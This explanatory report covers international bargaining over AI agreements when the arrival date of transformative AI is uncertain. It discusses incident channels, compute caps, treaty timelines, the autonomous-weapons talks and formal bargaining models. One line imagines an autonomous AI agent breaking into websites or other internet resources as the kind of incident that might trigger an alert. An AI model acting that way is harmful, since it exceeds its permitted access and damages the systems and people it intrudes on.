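# International bargaining over AI agreements when the arrival of transformative AI is uncertain

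## What is being negotiated, and why does the expected date matter?

In international bargaining over artificial intelligence (AI), governments try to agree on common rules for how they, and the companies on their territory, build and use AI systems. Most of the agreements under discussion are still only proposals. The United States and China matter most to them because most work on the most capable ("frontier") systems happens there. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Many other governments work through the United Nations. Its Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states on 23 November 2026 to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

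The parties to these talks do not know how long they have before AI becomes capable enough to transform economies and the balance of power. It may happen soon or take decades. A government that expects it in three years has different reasons to open talks and make concessions than one that expects it in thirty.

### The kinds of agreement

The least demanding agreement is a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set one up, along with a dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. To use the channel,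 both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Diplomats class such arrangements as confidence-building measures, which make each side's conduct more predictable without limiting what it may build. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley security laboratory hosted, listed incident sharing among them.

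Limits on military use are more demanding. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and, according to the US Treasury Secretary in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the meeting contained that understanding. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI in general. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks.) A larger group of states has spent more than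 a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

More ambitious agreements cover the means of building AI. Frontier systems need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours early agreements that define which AI capabilities should worry everyone and that make secret projects harder. For instance, world powers might track the location of all AI chips, or agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. These measures would let each side see more of what the other is doing without slowing development, and a stricter agreement could later build on that visibility.

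A cap limits development by setting a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI system. Finke points out that a cap, even one set below the amount developers commonly use, is not a pause, because better training data and algorithms would keep improving the systems beneath it. The parties could also raise the ceiling in steps as they grew more confident. Proposals do not always keep caps and pauses separate. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty, includes a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

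The most demanding proposals would halt the advance of the most capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of an agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition of states. The coalition would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the upper limit to train. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could produce more capable systems without exceeding the cap. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside facilities that the coalition monitors. Scher,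 Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The more an agreement demands of its parties, the more it depends on verification, which is how they check that the others are complying. A state loses little by wrongly trusting a hotline, but it could lose a great deal if it halts its frontier research while a rival secretly continues.

### What transformative AI means

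Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change economies or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which used the agricultural or industrial revolution as the measure. The definition describes the AI's effects and leaves open how it works or whether it thinks as a person does. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, a later explanation from the foundation where Karnofsky worked, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

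The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used a rival test: AI that replaces humans in at least half of all economically useful work. This sounds easier to measure, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has settled what counts as economically useful work, and finds the comparison with the industrial revolution hardly clearer. The choice of test matters for bargaining because AI could upset a military balance well before it took over half of that work. Two governments might therefore agree on all the technical evidence and still work to different deadlines because they have different events in mind.

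### From a forecast to a hazard rate

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. Forecasts vary widely even for a narrower milestone, AI that can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for it range from 2028 to 2033. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached.

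To use a timeline in a model of bargaining, one turns it into a hazard rate. The hazard rate, written λ, is the rate at which an event becomes due, given that it has not yet happened. Suppose a government's median is four years from now and, to keep things simple, that the rate never changes. The probability that transformative AI has still not arrived after t years is then e^(−λt). At four years that probability must equal one half, so

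λ = ln 2 / 4 = 0.173 a year.

The chance of arrival within any one year, if it has not come before, is 1 − e^(−0.173), or about 16%.

That 16% is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. Seen from today, the chance of arrival is about 16% in the first year, about 9% in the fourth, and 50% over all four years. There is also an 18% chance that it will not have arrived after ten years. A minister who hears "four years" and plans for one particular year has misread the forecast.

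The constant rate is a sensible starting point because it needs only one number from the forecaster, though it is slightly odd that a government which has seen nothing after four years should still expect to wait another four. A forecaster who thinks progress accumulates would have the rate rise as chips and algorithms improve, while one who suspects current methods will stall would have it fall.

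Two other quantities describe the government rather than the technology. Its time horizon is how far ahead it looks when weighing costs and benefits, and it ignores anything later. Its discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of benefit received one period later, and lies between 0 and 1. Discounting reduces the value of a benefit gradually the later it arrives. With δ = 0.95 a year, a benefit ten years away keeps about 60% of its value, and with δ = 0.80 it keeps about 11%. A short time horizon or a low discount factor can lead a government to neglect an event it fully expects.

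### Three clocks

Whether a given date is "soon" depends on what else has to happen before it. Public debate tends to merge three separate timelines.

One measures the time until the capability arrives. The hazard rate describes it, and no government can read it with any accuracy.

Another measures the time needed to negotiate an agreement and put it into force. The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging example. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after what one critic counted as the fourteenth year of discussion, the parties agreed to spend two more years working out a possible accord. They did not agree that it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on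 autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be, and that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations only a month before. Wide support evidently did little to shorten the process.

Time still matters after signing, because a strict agreement also needs working verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed the possible methods and found that the vast majority first need years of research and development. But they estimate that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor, which would sit beside an AI chip and check its work, in under two years. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras at once if the host let them in. A government in a hurry can therefore use more intrusive inspections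 instead of waiting for new technology, so how long an agreement takes depends partly on how much intrusion the parties will accept.

Finally, the expected date matters because leaders hold office for a limited time. Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons completed by the end of 2026. He leaves office that December with the deadline missed, and the year he has asked for to build an AI framework will run almost entirely under his successor. In the United States, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue with China and that it had shown little interest. A leader who expects transformative AI to arrive after leaving office would bear the political burden of an agreement but leave most of the benefit to others.

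Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that AI hardware will spread and that chip supply chains will become harder to monitor, and some such developments could make reliable verification impossible. If they are right, the last useful date for a strict agreement comes some time before transformative AI arrives, and a government that treats the arrival as its deadline is using the wrong date.

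### Three intuitions, and a hypothesis

People disagree about how a government's willingness to negotiate should change when the government comes to expect transformative AI sooner. They tend to give one of three answers.

Many campaigners and lawyers assume that a near date for transformative AI creates urgency. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, tells governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat technology executives' warnings as a demand for urgent legal work. Recent diplomacy between the United States and China lends this assumption some support. When American officials raised runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, their Chinese counterparts treated it as an almost theoretical worry and turned to export controls. By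 May 2026 the two governments were again discussing an emergency channel, after the American AI company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both capitals. Because Mythos already existed, the episode is stronger evidence that governments respond to a danger they can see than that they respond to a forecast. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, thinks that durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis.

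A second view is that a near date makes slow talks pointless. If a treaty takes ten years and the capability arrives in four, a government might reasonably spend its effort on defences at home. At the end of the weapons talks in Geneva, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," but he did not conclude that talks were pointless, and Brazil had joined six other countries in proposing that formal negotiations begin. Whether slow diplomacy is a reason to start early or not to start at all depends on how much time a government thinks remains.

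The third intuition is that a near date increases the reward for racing. Chatham House describes superintelligence as a prize that would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match, and reports that opponents of a slowdown regularly make this argument. Even a small lead then looks valuable. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Six months may seem to matter enormously if the decisive systems are two years away, but hardly matters if they are thirty years away. Such expectations also undermine trust. Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. The argument for racing assumes that the winner would control what it had built. Scher and colleagues deny this, and a government that came to agree with them would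 find the prize much less attractive.

Together, the three suggest that willingness to negotiate may be greatest when the expected date is neither distant nor very near. A distant date removes urgency, while a very near one leaves no time to finish negotiating and makes racing more tempting. This middling-horizon hypothesis is a conjecture to be tested, because plausible intuitions are not evidence for it.

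This claim can't be tested until "distant" and "near" are defined. A date is distant when it lies at or beyond the government's time horizon, and near when it leaves less time than the agreement would take to negotiate and put into force. The peak, if there is one, should therefore fall at different dates for different agreements. Two years may be plenty of time to set up a hotline but far too little for a halt that depends on new verification hardware. Some agreements may have no middle range. If a leader looks four years ahead and a treaty takes ten, then by the time the danger feels pressing, too little time is left to complete the treaty.

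Willingness is also better measured by concessions, especially those that governments now refuse, than by attendance at a dialogue, which requires little of a government. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to the confidential inner workings of its models, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. If a government came to expect transformative AI sooner and then opened its data centres to inspectors, that would support the urgency view, while tighter secrecy in response to the same news would support the racing view. Under the middling-horizon hypothesis, the same government would concede more as the expected date moves from thirty years away to ten, but less as it moves from ten to two.

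## Is there time for a treaty?

A government that expects transformative AI in four years needs to know whether talks can finish before then. Earlier negotiations varied widely in length. The table below shows how long nine of them took, measured from the month governments first convened a meeting or working group on the agreement. Standing disarmament committees handled the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, so the count for those two starts with the first full draft.

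| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | June 1958 | December 1959 | June 1961 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12.8 | 17.1 |
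| START I (US–Soviet nuclear cuts) | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 2.7 | – |
| Ottawa mine ban | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| New START (US–Russian nuclear cuts) | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | February 2022 | Adopted May 2025 | Not in force | 3.2 (to adoption) | – |

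The median time to signature is 2.8 years, counting adoption as signature for the Pandemic Agreement. The seven agreements that came into force took a median of 4.5 years to do so.

States adopted the Pandemic Agreement after 3.2 years of talks, but it was still incomplete. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) opened the talks in the third year of COVID-19 and set a deadline of May 2024, which they missed largely because rich and poor countries disagreed about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make from them. A year later the World Health Assembly adopted a text that left this question to an annex. The agreement cannot open for signature until states adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

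How long a treaty takes depends on when one starts counting. The test ban took 2.7 years from January 1994, but 42 years if one counts from 1954, when India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing. Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, almost ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready to sign. The final conference on the Antarctic Treaty lasted less than seven weeks because preparatory meetings had already run for more than a year.

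The longer counts of the time a treaty takes are probably the better guide for a strict AI treaty. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts on arms control and concluded that most agreements take decades to make. In most cases, specialists had worked on definitions and verification for years before official talks began, and the proposals then waited for a favourable political moment. Governments have done little of that work for a cap on training or a halt. An incident channel needs less of it, so the shorter counts are a fairer comparison for it.

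Ratification can delay a treaty long after states sign it. The test ban cannot take effect until all 44 states it names have ratified it, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues looked for features of 128 arms control agreements that might explain why some states sign but never ratify. Neither intrusive verification nor whether a treaty was bilateral or multilateral had a statistically significant effect. They suspect domestic politics, but they base this on individual cases and earlier research rather than their own data. During a long delay, a new government can also take office and reverse its predecessor's decision. Negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal avoided ratification by making it a political agreement, and President Trump later withdrew the United States from it.

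The table leaves out negotiations that failed, which makes treaties look quicker than they are. NATO and the Warsaw Pact discussed cutting their forces in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 and never agreed a treaty. Talks on inspections for biological weapons began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons and has yet to produce one. Eight of the nine agreements in the table were ready within ten years. With these three failures and the talks on autonomous weapons included, the figure is eight out of thirteen, or 62%. Those four additions are hand-picked, so this is not an estimate of the true success rate, but any fuller count of failures would also lower the figure. Bennett's study has the same weakness, since he chose his ten main treaties partly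 for their high ratification and compliance.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The autonomous-weapons talks are the longest-running attempt to write international rules for a use of AI. They began in November 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a first expert meeting. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts. The group produced eleven guiding principles in 2019. At a review conference in 2021, the parties could not agree to open treaty negotiations.

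In 2023 the parties gave the experts a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be any agreed text, including voluntary guidelines, whereas a protocol to the CCW binds the states that join it. The mandate therefore let the group work on content without first deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

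Support for a treaty grew as the mandate neared its end. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition, reported that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. The UN General Assembly then called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations." WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 supporters at the start of a one-week session in March 2026 and over 70 by the end, after a group of African states joined. On 4 September the experts adopted their final report by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text, which defines the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

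Two timetables had been proposed by October. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, a committee of the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

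The CCW, which meets in Geneva, decides by consensus. North Korea is not a member, but the United States, Russia, Israel and Belarus are. Although they were heavily outvoted at the UN in New York, any one of them could still block the same proposal in the CCW. The convention's last new protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). *UN talks fail to agree rules for 'killer robots'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates had to continue informally to get around its veto.

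Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the text changed over the last night. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording is the most detailed. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiating a "framework protocol." This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the presumption was dropped. By two in the morning, the draft would have had the parties "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions," and by half past three both phrases were gone. Its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept negotiations of any kind.

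The deal, reached a day after the conference should have closed, gave the government experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal force is undecided. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open," according to Anews. Any protocol would need the consent of every party at a later meeting. The 2003 protocol took three years after its adoption to enter into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would bind its first members in late 2031, eighteen years after the talks began.

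Reports differ on who resisted binding rules besides Russia and the United States. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel opposed them, while France wanted a hybrid document and Germany an "international instrument." The Guardian's account, relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, puts France and Germany among the opponents. It also reports that China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one, and that diplomats saw the American delegates as looking for a compromise while Russia obstructed. Most of the states on either list of opponents are developing autonomous weapons. The opponents did not doubt that the technology was coming, and several were already investing in it. This fits the view that states race when a technology is near better than the view that a near date creates urgency for a treaty.

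### How soon forecasters expect it

No major forecast uses exactly the definition of transformative AI given earlier, so the published dates are for related events. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group in California. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They also estimate that the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, it would take about 14 months to go from tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours to tasks that take 160 hours, roughly a working month.

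In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The question about general AI sets harder tests, including having a robot assemble a model car from instructions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median is 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The expert panel's median estimate is an 80% chance of broad agreement by 2100 that AGI exists,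 which implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

A foreign ministry that reads all three sources would have medians of roughly two, six and more than twenty years to choose from. Part of this spread comes from differing definitions, since software engineering could be automated long before every desk job. The rest is disagreement about the future, which more polling will not resolve soon.

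### The chance of finishing first

At a constant hazard rate λ, talks of length T finish before transformative AI arrives with probability

P = e^(−λT).

A median of four years gives λ = 0.173 a year, and a median of twenty gives 0.035. The last column of the table is for a government that thinks the two views equally likely.

| Length of talks | Median of 4 years | Median of 20 years | Equal weight |
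|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 93% | 82% |
| 5 years | 42% | 84% | 63% |
| 10 years | 18% | 71% | 44% |

The choice of forecast matters a great deal for ten-year talks but hardly at all for two-year talks, which have a good chance of finishing in time even under the shorter forecast. A government that is unsure which forecast is right should average the probabilities, not the dates. If it used the average of the two medians, twelve years, in the formula, it would give ten-year talks a 56% chance, although its own beliefs imply 44%.

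The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption of a constant arrival rate. If the rate instead starts at zero and climbs steadily, with the median arrival still at four years, the chance that two-year talks finish in time rises from 71% to 84%. The chance falls from 42% to 34% for five-year talks, and from 18% to about 1% for ten-year talks. Anyone who believes that progress accumulates therefore has more reason to hope for quick agreements and little reason to hope for ones that take a decade.

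Nobody knows in advance how long talks will take (T) either. Suppose they conclude at a constant rate of μ = 0.1 a year, so that they last ten years on average. If transformative AI arrives at a constant rate λ, the chance that talks finish first is μ/(μ + λ). With a median arrival time of four years, that chance is 37%, about double the 18% for talks that last exactly ten years, because some talks finish early.

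The formula also counts a treaty as a success if it takes effect just before transformative AI arrives. If inspectors need the agreement in force two years beforehand, five-year talks succeed only if transformative AI is at least seven years away. With a median arrival time of four years, this requirement lowers their chance of success from 42% to 30%. The formula also assumes that the talks and AI development do not affect each other. In practice, an alarming advance in AI could both bring the expected date closer and frighten governments into faster talks. An interim limit on training could push the date back while they negotiate.

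### What shortens talks

Two parties can reach agreement faster than 128, but they don't always. Washington and Moscow alone negotiated both START I and New START, yet START I took ten times as long. The Soviet side broke off the START I talks at the end of 1983, and they did not resume until March 1985. The two governments also had to work out how to count warheads and inspect missile bases. By 2009, the two sides had fifteen years of practice with those rules and could adapt them. The test ban also benefited from earlier work by scientists, who had been studying how to detect explosions by seismograph since 1976. This favours starting work on chip counting and secure processors now, even if no government yet wants an AI treaty that would use them.

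Willing states can also negotiate a treaty without the unwilling. In 1996, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a ban on landmines. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions in 2007, after the CCW had stalled. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, identify four departures from CCW practice: states committed to a shared goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. 111 states signed the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Wan and colleagues recommend the same route for autonomous weapons, arguing that the ban has damaged the reputation of states that use cluster munitions. This approach would work much less well for a cap on frontier training. Concern for its reputation might restrain a government that has other weapons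 to choose from, but a cap without the United States or China would leave most frontier development unrestricted.

Diplomats also control how often they meet. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* lists two five-day sessions of the autonomous-weapons group in 2026. The meeting that scheduled them lasted 31 minutes. Even Schialer's plan for a full protocol called for only 30 days of negotiation over two years. Treaties take years partly because negotiators meet so rarely, and governments could schedule more sessions if they thought the matter urgent.

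Bennett finds that successful arms control talks begin with a sense of urgency, from either a horrific use of the weapon or the threat of an imminent disaster. COVID-19 created that urgency for the Pandemic Agreement, but the talks still took three years. Drones have created similar urgency about autonomous weapons. Alabama Public Radio notes that the UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, although people still control these drones remotely. The casualties strengthened the case of states that already wanted rules but did not change the positions of Russia or the United States. An AI disaster might likewise do little for a treaty unless it hurt, or at least frightened, the governments that could block one.

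The effect of deadlines has the best experimental support. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker analysed experiments in which pairs of people bargained by computer over how to divide lottery tickets for a cash prize. If a pair did not agree within a few minutes, neither person received any tickets. A large share of the agreements came in the final seconds, and some pairs waited too long and got nothing. Changing the prizes and what the players knew about each other affected the terms of the deals much more than their timing.

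The players were bargaining over small prizes and didn't have to consult a parliament, but diplomats show the same habit. The Geneva deal came in the middle of the night after a week of stalemate. New START's negotiators were trying to finish before START I expired in December 2009, and signed four months late.

Both of those deadlines passed without disaster, as deadlines that governments set for themselves usually do. WHO members extended theirs by a year. The arrival of transformative AI would be a firmer deadline, but governments can't know when it will come. Roth's players could save their concessions for the end because they could watch the clock, whereas a government can't tell which month is the last one in which to make its best offer.

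A deadline also puts the most pressure on the parties that most want to avoid failure. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours at Geneva. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they did so because they feared going home with nothing. Russia could accept that outcome, and most of the concessions came from the other side.

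## Who gains when delay is costly?

Russia could hold firm in Geneva because it was willing to go home without an agreement. Bargaining theory predicts a similar advantage for a side that loses little by waiting. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard bargaining model in 1982, and later work added the risk that an outside event ends the talks. With that addition, the model shows how the expected date of transformative AI changes the terms each government can get.

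### Taking turns to make offers

Suppose two states will share a gain worth 1 in total if they reach an agreement. For an AI agreement, the gain might be fewer accidents and less money spent on racing. State 1 proposes a division. State 2 can accept it, which ends the talks, or reject it and make a counter-offer one period later. They take turns making offers until one of them accepts. Each period of delay multiplies the gain's value by δ1 for state 1 and by δ2 for state 2.

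*ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides by Osborne (2018), starts with shorter versions of the game. If state 1 makes the only offer, it can demand everything, because state 2 gets nothing by refusing. If state 2 can make one counter-offer before the talks end, it can demand everything in the second period, which is worth δ2 to it today. State 1 therefore has to offer δ2 at the start and keeps 1 − δ2. If δ2 is 0.9, being able to make a counter-offer raises state 2's share from nothing to 90%.

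In Rubinstein's game there is no last round, but the position is the same every time a given state proposes. Let x be the share state 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share state 2 keeps when it does. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting for its own turn pointless:

1 − x = δ2 · y

1 − y = δ1 · x

Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2).

In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) prove that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it would not carry out. State 2 accepts the first offer because it would get nothing better by refusing. With δ = 0.9 for both states, the state that proposes first gets 53%.

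That small advantage disappears when offers follow each other quickly. Let r1 and r2 be the yearly rates at which the two states discount the future, and let Δ be the time between offers in years. Then δ1 = e^(−r1Δ), which is close to 1 − r1Δ when Δ is small. The top of the fraction becomes r2Δ and the bottom (r1 + r2)Δ. The Δs cancel, so

state 1's share = r2 / (r1 + r2).

The more patient side gets more because its rival loses more by waiting. If state 1 discounts at 3% a year and state 2 at 10%, state 1 gets 77% of the gains from agreement. Even with a year between offers, it would get 78% if it proposed first and 76% if it proposed second.

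A state can sometimes make itself more patient before the talks start. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before facing the miners' union. Muthoo also argues that poor countries are usually in more of a hurry than rich ones, so they tend to get worse trade deals.

The 77% figure depends on each state losing a fixed proportion of the gain per period of delay. If each state instead loses a fixed amount per period, the state that loses less takes all or nearly all of the gain, however small the difference. Governments probably face both kinds of loss, so the finding that the state less harmed by delay gets more is more reliable than the exact share.

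### When the talks may be overtaken

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two reasons to settle, impatience and the risk that the talks break down. Muthoo describes two firms bargaining over the returns from a new technology that would become obsolete if an outsider invented a better one. Transformative AI could likewise arrive during talks between two governments and make what they are bargaining over obsolete.

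Suppose transformative AI arrives at a constant hazard rate λ. If it arrives before the states reach an agreement, they receive their breakdown payoffs, b1 and b2, measured in the same units as their combined gain from an agreement. A payoff of 0.5 means a state expects to get half as much if AI arrives without an agreement as the agreement would have given both states together.

Let x now be state 1's share when offers come quickly. Waiting costs state 1 (r1 + λ)x a year, because it discounts its share and might lose the chance to collect it. Against this it can set λb1, the chance of receiving its breakdown payoff instead. State 2's position is the same with a share of 1 − x. The two settle where waiting costs them equally, since the side that lost less by waiting could otherwise insist on a little more:

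(r1 + λ)x − λb1 = (r2 + λ)(1 − x) − λb2

Rearranging gives

x = [r2 + λ + λ(b1 − b2)] / (r1 + r2 + 2λ).

The formula above applies when each state values a share in proportion to the share's size. Binmore and colleagues give a more general version in their 1989 survey. Muthoo adds that a state that dislikes risk more than its rival does would get less.

A state refuses any deal worth less to it than letting the talks drag on until transformative AI arrives. For state 1, that is worth λb1/(r1 + λ), its breakdown payoff discounted for the expected wait. A deal can satisfy both states only if

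λb1/(r1 + λ) + λb2/(r2 + λ) < 1.

In this model, a near arrival date never rules out an agreement when the breakdown payoffs add up to 1 or less. It can do so if both governments are optimistic about a race. Suppose each discounts at 3% and expects a breakdown payoff of 0.6. They can find a deal while the hazard rate is below 0.15, which means a median arrival more than 4.6 years away. With a nearer median, no division satisfies both. This supports the view that near dates encourage racing, but only between rivals who both expect to do well.

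Binmore and colleagues show that the option to leave the talks has no effect unless it is worth more than the share a state would get by staying. If a state would get half by staying, an alternative worth 0.4 changes nothing, but one worth 0.6 raises its share to 0.6. A breakdown payoff, by contrast, affects the terms even when it is small, because neither side can prevent the event that triggers it. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) studies a further option, in which a state can impose a settlement by legal, military or political means at some loss.

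### Four illustrative cases

The inputs in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves. They are not estimates for any real government.

| Case | Discount rates (r1, r2) | Hazard rate | Breakdown payoffs (b1, b2) | State 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient against impatient, no clock | 0.03, 0.10 | 0 | 0, 0 | 77% |
| The same states, with a shared clock | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0, 0 | 57% |
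| One state expects to do well without a deal | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.5, 0.1 | 67% |
| The states disagree about the date | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.25 for state 1, 0.04 for state 2 | 0, 0 | 20% |

A hazard rate of 0.20 puts the median arrival of transformative AI three and a half years away. It also raises the rate at which each state loses by waiting, from 0.03 to 0.23 for state 1 and from 0.10 to 0.30 for state 2. State 2 then loses only about a third more than state 1 by waiting, rather than more than three times as much. This shared risk reduces the advantage of patience, so a patient government would get better terms by negotiating while transformative AI still looks distant, and an impatient one by negotiating once it looks close.

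Breakdown payoffs matter more when patience matters less. With equal patience and no clock, the two states in the third case would split the gain equally. With the clock, State 1 gets 61% of the gain if the median arrival is twenty years away and 67% if it is three and a half years away. Raising its breakdown payoff by a further 0.1 would add about 2.7 percentage points to its share in the twenty-year case and 4.3 in the other. If more chips or better defences at home improve a government's expected payoff from failed talks, they also improve the terms it can get in an agreement, and the improvement is larger when the expected arrival is near. A government could therefore build up its AI capability quickly and still want a treaty.

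In the last case, state 1's median is just under three years and state 2's about seventeen. Each state uses its own hazard rate to work out what waiting costs. With no breakdown payoffs, state 1's share is

(r2 + λ2) / (r1 + λ1 + r2 + λ2) = 0.07 / 0.35 = 20%.

The worried state accepts a fifth of the gain because it thinks it may soon lose the chance of getting anything. This result assumes that each state knows what the other believes and that neither changes its mind. In real talks, evidence about AI would probably change both states' forecasts.

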